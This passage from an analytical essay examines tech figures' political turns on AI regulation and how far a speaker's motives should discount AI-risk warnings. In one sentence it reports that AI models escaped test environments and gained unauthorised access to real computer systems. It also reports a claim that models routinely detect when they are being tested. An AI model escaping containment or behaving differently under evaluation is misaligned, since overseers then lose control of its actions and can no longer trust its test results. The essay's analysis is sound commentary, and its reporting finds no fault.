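### Srinivasan's new states

Srinivasan would rather leave a bad institution than try to change it. In a 2013 talk to start-up founders, he urged them to "build an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology". He borrowed the terms "voice" (complaining or voting) and "exit" (going elsewhere) from the economist Albert Hirschman. A customer who dislikes a shop can write to the manager or use another shop, and Srinivasan thinks citizens should have the second option too.

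His 2022 book *The Network State* explains how to create that option. A founder first gathers people online around a shared moral principle. The members learn to act together, pool their money to buy land in many places, and link these places through the internet and a common cryptocurrency. They publish a running count of their population, income and property. Once these numbers are large enough, the community seeks diplomatic recognition from existing governments. One of the book's examples is a society whose members have opted out of the medicine rules set by the FDA, the agency he blamed for the failures of 2020.

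The hard part is getting a government to recognize the community. Until one does, its apartments and campuses remain subject to the laws of the countries where they stand, so people who want to escape existing states need those states' permission. In 2024, Srinivasan nevertheless opened a live-in school in Malaysia, close to Singapore, for would-be founders of such communities.

### Musk, who warns and builds

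In 2014 Musk said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and called for some regulatory oversight. The next year he helped found OpenAI, largely because he feared that Google would control the technology. He later fell out with OpenAI too. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, and the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. He said he would pause AI if he could, but did not think a pause was realistic, so he preferred to build a safer system himself.

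Several founders of AI companies have reasoned this way. Even if all of them are sincere, together they can produce the race they say they fear, because every new company gives the others another reason to hurry.

Musk has both supported and opposed government oversight of AI. Fortune (2024) names him as a supporter of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. According to press accounts cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), he phoned Trump in May 2026 to help stop an executive order on AI testing. The order would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Four months later, Musk backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

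Someone who fears AI and distrusts federal security agencies could take all three positions without contradiction. The same positions would also suit a developer trying to catch up, since he gains when his rivals slow down and loses when an agency delays his own release. Musk's public statements aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Yudkowsky's appeal to governments he distrusts

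In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky asks when an outsider can reasonably believe he has noticed something experts missed. An outsider shouldn't expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. Many other institutions have no such mechanism. In some, the people who make decisions gain nothing by making good ones. In others, the people who know better can't prove it to the people in charge. Sometimes nobody can escape a bad arrangement by acting alone, as when scientists keep publishing in a journal they dislike because employers respect it.

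Yudkowsky's most painful example concerns babies who can't absorb food and live on an intravenous formula. The standard American formula contained soybean oil, which could damage their livers. A fish-oil formula used in Europe seemed much safer, but for years the FDA did not approve it, and babies died. He blames the system rather than a villain. In his account, regulators, doctors and researchers each followed their own incentives, and none of them was in a position to fix it.

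In a Time essay of March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. "Shut it all down," he wrote, and he said states should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A reader of the book might have expected him to want the government kept well away from AI.

His two positions are more compatible than they seem. If one company stops developing AI, a rival takes its place, so even executives who want to stop keep going. No company can escape this bad arrangement by acting alone, and the usual solution is an agreement that binds everyone. He is also asking governments for something fairly simple. Enforcing a halt would mostly mean finding and closing large data centres, whereas an agency that certified AI systems as safe would have to understand them. The FDA he describes in his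 book refuses too much, but that fault would matter less in an agency whose whole job was to enforce a ban.

But his own book gives reasons to doubt the plan. A halt would require rival governments to give up military and economic advantages for years, and officials in foreign ministries have bad incentives too. An agency with the power to close data centres might use that power for other purposes, as Thiel expects.

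### Fear of the technology and fear of the authority

Despite their quarrel, Thiel and Yudkowsky both think AI could end in disaster, expect institutions to perform badly, and think a real halt would need worldwide enforcement. They disagree about which danger is greater, and this alone is enough to lead them to opposite policies.

Suppose two people distrust governments equally. Both think a global AI authority would have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and both consider that as bad as extinction. The table shows how they might judge a proposal to create one.

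| | Risk of AI catastrophe without the authority | Risk of AI catastrophe with it | Added risk of tyranny | Total with the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 40% | 10% | 10% | About 20% |
| Second person | 4% | 1% | 10% | About 11% |

The first person should support the authority because it halves his total risk, and the second should oppose it because it nearly triples his. They agree about whether governments are trustworthy, so arguing about that would not change either man's mind about the policy.

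Yudkowsky and Andreessen are at opposite extremes. Yudkowsky is so sure that AI would kill everyone that he could think even worse of governments and still want a halt. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", and someone who thinks the danger is almost zero will see only harm in giving anyone authority over AI. Thiel takes both AI and the authority that would control it seriously as dangers, but considers the authority more dangerous.

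Like Thiel, Srinivasan fears governments more than technology, but he is more hopeful because he thinks people can still escape them. People can leave a government with borders, but they could not escape the world state Thiel fears or a superhuman AI, which could follow them anywhere. A network state is therefore no use to Yudkowsky, even though he has a low opinion of the FDA.

Musk fits the scheme least well. He fears the technology and sometimes the authority, but he also cares who builds the technology, and he trusts himself more than he trusts his rivals. A builder who thinks that way can support restraint in general and still object to most restraints on his own company.

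Thiel and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how closely a government would have to watch people to enforce a halt to AI development. The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips, which very few factories can make, so inspectors could watch factories and data centres without monitoring what people type. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book, suggest international monitoring of anyone who has more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. Thiel's fear of intrusive surveillance becomes more realistic if programmers learn to train dangerous models on much less hardware, because inspectors would then have to inspect ever smaller machines.

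### Four explanations of the technology right

Fear of authority helps explain why Andreessen opposes AI regulation, but not why he, Musk and others switched their support to Trump when they did. The earlier account of "the Deal", in which a promise of public honour was broken, suggests that they did so out of resentment. There are at least three rival explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

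| Explanation | When people should move | Who should move |
|---|---|---|
| Resentment | Soon after insults or a loss of esteem | The people whom politicians and the press criticised most |
| Material interest | When a tax or rule threatens their assets | Owners of cryptocurrency, AI companies and start-ups |
| Prior belief | Early, or whenever a party's policies drift away from views they already hold | People with a long record of opposing the state |
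| Movement towards power | When one side looks likely to win, or just after it has won | People who need the government's goodwill, whatever their views |

Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*, written before the 2024 election, makes the most detailed case for financial motives, though it also lists cultural causes. It argues that taxes and regulation mattered less to technology companies while the industry was booming, and much more after the 2022 downturn. Under Biden, antitrust officials sued the largest companies and made it harder for them to buy small ones. This hurt start-up investors in two ways, because a start-up's owners hope either to become the next Google or to sell to it. Hostile regulators also threatened the value of cryptocurrency, which depends on how many people and institutions adopt it.

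The dates of Andreessen's turn fit this explanation well. In December 2023 Horowitz announced that their firm would support candidates based only on their attitude to technology. In July 2024 Andreessen called Biden's proposed tax on unrealised gains the final straw. For households worth more than $100 million, the proposal would have counted a rise in the value of their shares as income before they sold any. A founder whose stake in a private company rose by $40 million could have owed about $10 million, payable in instalments.

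He later described the White House meetings as decisive. He told The New York Times that the firm had hoped the campaign against cryptocurrency would pass, and "had to get involved in politics" when officials threatened to do the same to AI. But Horowitz had made his announcement five months before the meetings. The campaign against cryptocurrency, the tax and the threatened action against AI all directly threatened the firm's investments, which included xAI and the French AI company Mistral, so all of his changing accounts support the view that he acted out of financial interest.

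He had a real complaint about how regulators treated cryptocurrency, but he exaggerated it. He told Rogan that the administration had "debanked" more than 30 technology start-ups, meaning that banks had closed their accounts under government pressure. He later described the victims in the New York Times interview as "an entire generation of founders". Documents released in 2024 and 2025 show that a federal regulator did ask roughly two dozen banks to pause or limit their cryptocurrency business. But the documents mostly concern services that the banks wanted to offer, and contain little about founders' own accounts.

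Prior belief is a better explanation for Thiel's positions. In 1995 he and David Sacks, who later became Trump's AI adviser, published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on multiculturalism at Stanford. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, are hostile to Thiel but say he has feared world government for at least twenty years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, traces his case against the regulatory state back thirty years and notes that he backed Trump "before it was safe". In 2016 supporting Trump made Thiel an outcast in much of Silicon Valley, and most forecasters expected Trump to lose.

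Lichtenberg still finds the theology too convenient for an investor, and some of Thiel's remarks support the suspicion. Thiel told the Hoover interviewer that he wondered what marginal tax rates would be in a world state that nobody could leave. In the San Francisco lectures, he listed tax treaties and financial surveillance as features of an "Antichrist-like system" and complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money".

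If Thiel wanted only lighter regulation, however, he would have had little reason to write *The Pope and the Antichrist*, his 2026 essay with Sam Wolfe in *First Things*. Most of the essay interprets hints in Pope Benedict XVI's writings that the world was near its end. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and doesn't discuss regulation. Thiel's beliefs and interests have supported the same positions for so long that we can't separate their influence on his politics, but his record is evidence against a recent grievance as the cause.

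In a 2013 talk, Srinivasan proposed leaving the United States. The Recode episode came seven years later, so it can't have given him the idea. But he already had some grievance in 2013, since he predicted in the same talk that politicians and journalists would blame Silicon Valley for destroying jobs.

Andreessen's support for Clinton in 2016 is only weak evidence against the idea that his later politics grew out of beliefs he already held. Like many founders at the time, he may already have disliked regulation while voting for Democrats. That would explain why he could change his political support, but not why he did so when he did.

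Musk is the best example of resentment as a possible motive. He says he voted for Biden in 2020. In August 2021 the White House invited General Motors, Ford and Stellantis to an event on electric cars but not Tesla, which made far more electric cars than any of them. Musk complained about the snub publicly and often. In May 2022 he announced that he would vote Republican because the Democrats had become the party of "division & hate". As a carmaker, he had a financial reason to stay with the Democrats, who supported subsidies for electric cars. But by then he was also quarrelling with regulators and had new views on immigration and gender, so the snub may have been only one of several causes.

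The theory doesn't fit Mark Zuckerberg well. Hardly any founder received worse press after 2016, when many progressives blamed Facebook for Trump's victory. If insults had driven him to the right, he should have moved early. But Kahn describes him as a critic of Trump in the first term who became a vocal supporter only after Trump returned to office.

Anger and self-interest are also hard to distinguish. Noahpinion points out that hostile coverage often comes before hostile legislation, so a founder who is furious about an article may be worried about the law that could follow.

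*Power.* Zuckerberg's timing fits someone who moves towards whoever governs. So does some of the support Trump attracted in the summer of 2024, when he was the favourite and, as Noahpinion put it at the time, backing him was "probably a good business move". Thiel's support in 2016 is the clearest exception. Musk's break with Trump in June 2025 is another, because Trump was then president and controlled contracts worth billions to Musk's companies, though the two later made up.

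### The test of 2026

The Trump administration's own restrictions on AI were a better test of the investors' motives than anyone's memories. The investors should have objected to the restrictions if they opposed government control as such, even under a friendly president, and kept quiet if they wanted access to power.

Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March 2026, led the campaign against the voluntary testing order in May, with help from Musk and Zuckerberg. According to Kahn, he feared that the order would work as a licence in practice and that a later administration would make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order. Trump postponed it on the day he was due to sign it.

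The following month the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of a new model, after a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its own. Sacks objected in a public post, which Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes. He wrote that Trump had been "exactly right" to favour innovation a year earlier, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril." The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the change was "hugely bearish" for investors. Krugman had predicted that technologists who backed Trump would soon be "very, very sorry".

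Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* argues that investors got a worse version of what they had accused Biden of planning. It quotes Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's original AI policy, saying federal policy had become "worse than the direction of AI policy under the Biden administration". Techdirt's other article concludes that the investors had wanted access and power all along.

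Sacks's conduct partly answers that charge, since he opposed the restrictions under a president he supported, as both his beliefs and his interests would predict. But he criticized Trump far more gently than Andreessen criticized Biden, and none of the accounts reports that he or the others withdrew their support. Access may explain the difference in tone, since people who can call the president have less need to denounce him. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes Andreessen's firm, which manages $90 billion, as a key adviser to White House officials on AI. Techdirt is right that access matters, but investors can want access in order to protect their investments or promote their beliefs.

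### People who stayed with the Democrats

Explanations drawn only from those who turned are likely to apply equally to some who did not. Most of the industry did not turn, as Noahpinion stressed even at the height of the excitement in 2024, and some of those who stayed had the same fortunes, critics and things to lose.

PayPal made four of its early executives rich at about the same time. Thiel, Sacks and Musk became allies of Trump, while Hoffman remained one of his leading opponents. Thiel and Hoffman had already argued about politics as Stanford students, Thiel from the right and Hoffman from the left, which suggests that their earlier beliefs explain their differences better than anything that happened to them later.

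Hoffman's views also suit his investments. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", that is, of using scare stories to win rules that protect it from competitors. Hoffman defended the company as "one of the good guys", according to Fortune (2025), and acknowledged that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it. An investor in Anthropic has less to fear from safety rules than an investor in many small start-ups. Financial interests may therefore explain some of the industry's disagreement about AI policy, even where they don't explain party loyalty.

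Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, is harder to explain by self-interest. Like Andreessen's firm, he opposed California's AI safety bill, and he was rich enough that he too stood to pay the proposed tax on unrealised gains. But he campaigned against Trump in 2024 and quarrelled publicly with Musk about it. Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and has been among the Democrats' largest donors. He left Facebook in 2008 and so escaped most of the criticism Zuckerberg faced, but he also holds a very different view of AI and has spent heavily on research into its risks.

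Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, had both a financial motive and a personal grievance. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued him personally in December 2020, and the Biden administration inherited the case and pursued it for almost three years before dropping its claims against him. Yet in 2024 he gave more than $10 million in cryptocurrency to a group supporting Kamala Harris. Ripple gave about $5 million to Trump's inauguration.

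## When a motive should lower trust in a warning

Larsen had both a grievance and a financial motive, and neither predicted where his money went. Sometimes, though, a motive is plain, as when the head of a company that sells AI says AI may be dangerous. Listeners who can't check the danger themselves then have to decide how much to discount his warning.

### The genetic fallacy

The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. A dream is not evidence about a molecule, but later experiments confirmed the ring. Rejecting his theory because it came from a dream would have been an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin. The same mistake can lead people to trust a warning too much because a researcher gave up a fortune to deliver it, even though the researcher may still be wrong.

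The origin of a belief does matter in a more limited way. Suppose a traveller believes it is three o'clock because of the station clock, then learns that the clock stopped last week. She has lost her reason for thinking it is three, but she hasn't learned that it isn't, so she should go back to whatever she would have guessed without the clock. Learning that a witness is biased should have much the same effect.

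A motive should lower trust less when people can check the claim. If a mathematician publishes a proof to humiliate a rival, readers can still go through the proof. Warnings about AI usually mix claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't. According to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The owners of those systems can look for signs of an intrusion, whatever the companies hoped to gain from the announcement. But when an executive predicts that next year's model will be far more dangerous, listeners depend mostly on his judgement and honesty.

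### What a motive does to the odds

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some risk is serious, and then hears a warning about it from an expert who has nothing to gain. She would give the warning 80 per cent of the time if the risk were serious and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such risks, 100 would be serious, and she would warn about 80 of those and 90 of the other 900. So 80 of her 170 warnings would be right, and the reader should now put the chance at about 47 per cent.

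An expert who sells protection against a risk might warn 90 per cent of the time if it were serious and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. Out of the same 1,000 risks, he would give 90 correct warnings and 720 false ones, so his warning should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that a risk is serious to only about 11 per cent. The table adds an employee who would lose her job for speaking up, and shows what the reader should think if each of them stays silent.

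| Expert | Warns if the risk is serious | Warns if it is not | Reader's estimate after a warning | Reader's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Gains by warning | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Loses by warning | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

The salesman's warning is almost no evidence of danger, but it doesn't push the estimate below 10 per cent. It would do so only if he were more likely to warn about harmless things than dangerous ones, and a profit motive gives him no reason to be. So if a critic shows that an executive profits from fear, people have a reason to ignore the executive but not to think that AI is safe.

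Agreement among many people with the same motive is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Ten salesmen who judged independently would together raise the estimate to about 27 per cent, but colleagues who own the same shares and hear the same rumours don't judge independently. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Their signatures should count for much less than 1,386 independent opinions. But a real slowdown could cost many of them money, so it would be odd to treat them all as salesmen.

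In real cases nobody knows the percentages. Anyone who calls an executive's warning worthless is guessing that he would have been almost as likely to give it if there were no danger. Readers can test that guess by checking what he said before he had anything to sell and whether he repeats the warning when it hurts his business.

### How audiences react to motives and hypocrisy

Experiments suggest that people discount biased sources, though not always sensibly. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in who had paid for them. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial as when the government's National Institutes of Health had. They discounted company-funded trials whether the methods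 were strong or weak. Some suspicion was reasonable, because companies can bury bad results, but the rigorous trials deserved less of it because their design left a sponsor less room to cheat.

An accusation alone can make people much less likely to believe a claim. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), Barnes and colleagues showed students and other adults a series of scientific claims, each followed by an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist could lower belief in a claim as much as attacks on the evidence. An alleged conflict of interest lowered belief about as much as alleged fraud, even though fraud leaves a scientist with no evidence and a scientist with a conflict of interest may have done the work properly.

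Audiences also care whether people follow their own advice. Attari, Krantz and Weber ran two large online surveys about a climate researcher who recommended flying less and saving energy at home (*Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice*, 2016). Participants found the researcher much less credible, and were less inclined to take the advice, if they had read that he or she had a large carbon footprint. The effect was large even among people who thought climate change important. In a 2019 follow-up, the same psychologists found that a communicator's footprint also affected support for the policies he or she recommended, but that much of the damage disappeared if the communicator had since reduced it.

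A climate researcher's flights may indicate how sincere the researcher is or how hard the advice is to follow, but they aren't evidence about how carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere. An AI executive who says his industry might end human life but keeps working in it invites more suspicion. He might not believe the warning, or he might expect less careful rivals to build the technology if he stops, which is the reason Musk gives.

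Despite this apparent hypocrisy, most Americans seem to accept the warnings. In September 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most people believed AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned that AI could threaten human survival, though people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm each other. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in October about eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control, and few had much confidence in either party to manage it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

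People can agree with a warning without trusting the person who gives it. Someone who has feared intelligent machines since childhood, for example, may agree with Amodei but not trust him. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Evidently, many people who share the companies' fears don't want to leave the solution to them. To measure trust directly, a pollster could give several groups the same warning but attribute it to a different speaker in each group.

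### The charge that doom is marketing

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory government testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse his company of using frightening scenarios to advertise its products and of seeking strict rules that would lock in its dominance. Seymour had already made the first accusation in Jacobin, and Sacks had made the second.

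The two accusations call for different evidence. If companies spread fear to advertise their products, we would expect them to stress how powerful those products are and avoid anything that would cost them sales. If they spread it to win favourable regulation, we would expect them to ask for rules that they can meet and newcomers can't.

Amodei's proposals only partly fit the second pattern. A large company can afford auditors and risk assessments more easily than a small one. But he also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would bind whoever has the best model. He would let the government block releases, and even training inside a company. Anthropic knew what that could mean because the government had taken its best models off the market for 20 days in June (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). A company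 that only wanted protection from competitors would take a considerable risk by asking for such a regulator.

Some critics object to a company's conflict of interest without accusing anyone of lying. In September, after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the harms of AI worse. But he objected that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, and pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of his company to bank supervision, but Karpf replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. His argument against letting companies regulate themselves would hold even if every warning were sincere and correct.

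*What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) calls the industry's talk of superhuman AI speculative hype, which SpaceX used in its pitch to investors. Maréchal also thinks that many of the people behind the hype believe it, and traces their beliefs to the TESCREAL bundle. If she is right, a sales motive may explain why companies repeat the idea so often, but not why their leaders believe it. Her essay is weaker where it treats the view that AI is the most transformative technology of all time as a product of a "cult", because the evidence for or against that view is what AI systems can do, not how odd some of its believers are.

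One reply to the marketing charge is that people feared AI long before OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Neither man had an AI product to sell, nor did Wiener when he gave his warning in 1960. So the companies did not invent the fear, but they could still be exploiting it.

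Advertising is also a poor explanation for warnings from the many people who are trying to stop the companies, even if it explains some executives' words. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

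Some have also lost money, or expected to, for speaking freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

### Coxon's resignation

A sacrifice is useful evidence of sincerity when sincere people are much more likely to make it than insincere people. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. Employees there receive no shares until they have stayed six months, so he left with none. If he had waited, he would have received his first shares in about November, the month the company went public. "I no longer have anything to gain by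 juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

Coxon could have given the same warning two months later and kept the shares, so his departure is stronger evidence that he is sincere than most resignations would be. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their stock. A reader might at first think it equally likely that Coxon is sincere and that he mainly wants attention. If 20 per cent of sincere researchers in his place would leave before their shares arrived, but only 2 per cent of attention-seekers would, then his leaving should make the reader about 91 per cent confident that he is sincere.

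There are two reasons to make the estimate less favourable. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so if frightening warnings do raise the value of AI companies, he could profit from his own. His posts also reached more than 100 million people within a day, and fame can be worth more than a few months' stock. But he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which someone promoting an investment would be unlikely to do, and he could hardly have counted on so large an audience.

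Coxon's sincerity makes his reports from inside the companies more credible, including his claims that AI's developers really do fear it might wipe out humanity before 2030 and that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. It does much less to show that his forecasts of catastrophe are right. Marcus also drew this distinction between reports and forecasts.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would lead to it. Admitting this weakened his story, which makes the rest of his account more believable. In Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger replies that Coxon is correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet. That reply is hard to see as advertising for a company that sells itself as the careful one. A sceptic could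 still call it marketing, because an uncontrollable product sounds even more powerful, but if the marketing theory fits both "we have this under control" and "we have no plan", nothing an employee says could count against it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable.

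Forecasters tried to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to study the waiting periods. The table gives the central estimates from both.

| Measure | What it would postpone | By how long | Estimate from |
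|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

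The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Waiting periods also have a limited effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is a little too low. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently support his, because an error in the shared model would affect both.

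These estimates concern the benefit of the delay, but sincerity depends on what the company gives up for it. A company could sacrifice a great deal for a measure that turned out to be useless, or help the world greatly while giving up nothing. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. This is a good argument that the wait won't make anyone safe, but it doesn't show whether Amodei was sincere.

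The training delay seems to have cost Anthropic little. The company announced it 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion, so the news couldn't put off buyers in the flotation. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. Investors may have liked the delay, or at least thought it would cost little. They may also have been reacting to rumours, which Nolan describes, that weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought them overblown. A rise in the share price doesn't show that the company delayed its model in order to cause one.

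Anthropic's staff changes may be a better signal. According to Nolan, it had moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that build and run its models, to indefinite work on alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. A company that only wanted a headline could have announced the delay and left its engineers where they were. But outsiders can't easily tell how many of the reassigned employees will still be doing safety work in a year. The evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside AI companies, with roughly the same access as employees, could check that.

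The delay is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings. Coxon's resignation is much stronger evidence of Coxon's sincerity. The delay would have been stronger evidence if the leaders had announced it before the flotation, or had also stopped the research that continued during the six weeks.

### How often speakers argue from motives

People who argue about AI at length seldom rely on claims about motives. *Why They Disagree*, by Koçak and colleagues, sorts the arguments about extinction in Lex Fridman's podcast interviews from 2018 to March 2026 by their causal stories. It identifies 38 such stories on the optimistic side. One was that prominent men in science fear AI because they are used to being the cleverest people around, and another was that predictions of doom resemble a new religion. Each came up once among about 100 optimistic arguments. Two more speakers traced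 the fear to fiction and culture. The most common story, told by ten speakers, was that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

Even the comparison with religion included a claim about evidence, that people who predict doom make up a mechanism when someone asks for one. Andreessen similarly called the fear of AI religious speculation, arguing that it made no testable predictions and contradicted itself by imagining a machine both brilliant and stupid. Yudkowsky can answer that argument by describing a specific way a system might deceive its operators and escape, but he couldn't do much to answer a bare accusation that he was religious.

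Pessimists explained their opponents' views psychologically a little more often. Six said that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety, and their arguments included the claim that researchers avoid the subject because it is unsettling. These arguments made up about 5 per cent of the pessimistic total, so although both sides explain their opponents' views this way, neither depends on it.

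Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers from industry were less likely than others to be pessimistic about AI. If warnings of doom were mainly a sales technique, industry speakers should have been more pessimistic. But the finding covers all kinds of AI risk and many kinds of company, so a few AI developers could still be using fear to sell.

These results come from what guests told a friendly host in public. Some may have been too polite to question their opponents' motives, and newspaper columns would probably contain many more attacks on motives. The counts also don't rule out the influence of motives, because a person protecting his investments will usually give other reasons.

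### People who profit from reassurance

The same arithmetic applies to people who would lose money if the public took the risk seriously. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the September weekend when he first called for a slowdown. Parekh writes that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money.

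Suppose an executive in Huang's position would play down a risk 95 per cent of the time if it were not serious and 80 per cent of the time if it were. A reader who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the risk was serious should lower that estimate only to about 9 per cent after hearing him play it down. If he gave a warning instead, the reader should raise it to about 31 per cent. His reassurance is therefore weak evidence that the risk is not serious, but it is not evidence of danger, and a pessimist who treats Nvidia's profits as proof that AI will kill people also commits the genetic fallacy.

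Motives can be mixed in less obvious ways. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but its reputation depends partly on its forecasts that AI will advance very quickly. Critics who have spent years calling AI overrated would be embarrassed to change their minds. When LeCun told Fridman that the risks were manageable, he worked for Meta, which was developing its own AI. Readers can discount his confidence for that reason, but they still have to answer his arguments.

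AI companies gain more from some parts of their message than from others. A developer benefits if people think its technology is extremely powerful, and suffers if they decide nobody should build it. The most convenient message for Anthropic is that AI is very dangerous but that a careful company can build it safely, which is close to what Amodei says. In the essay announcing the delay, he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also said he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

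Amodei's motive is therefore a better reason to doubt his reassurance than his warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Without an argument that outsiders can check, Amodei's assurance that his company can build AI safely deserves about as much weight as Huang's dissent.

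## How communities recruit, reward and restrain their members

A listener can identify Huang's or Amodei's stake in the future of AI and discount their claims accordingly. Communities are harder to judge because a group can lean towards a belief even when all its members say honestly what they think. It may attract people who already lean that way, pay them to work on the problem and lose touch with those who change their minds. The AI-safety and rationalist communities are the best-documented case, partly because their members criticise one another at length in public.

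### Four ways into AI safety

An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group of specialists decides what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared particle physicists, who spend years studying the errors of their own detectors, with molecular biologists, who often just try a variation when an experiment fails. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy applied the idea to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one community with its own values and methods. To find out how this community sustains itself, they analysed four channels through which it draws people in and produces knowledge.

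| Channel | What it offers a newcomer | How it could favour a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Web forums and career advice | Readers, friends and a route to a job | People who find the arguments weak stop reading and never apply |
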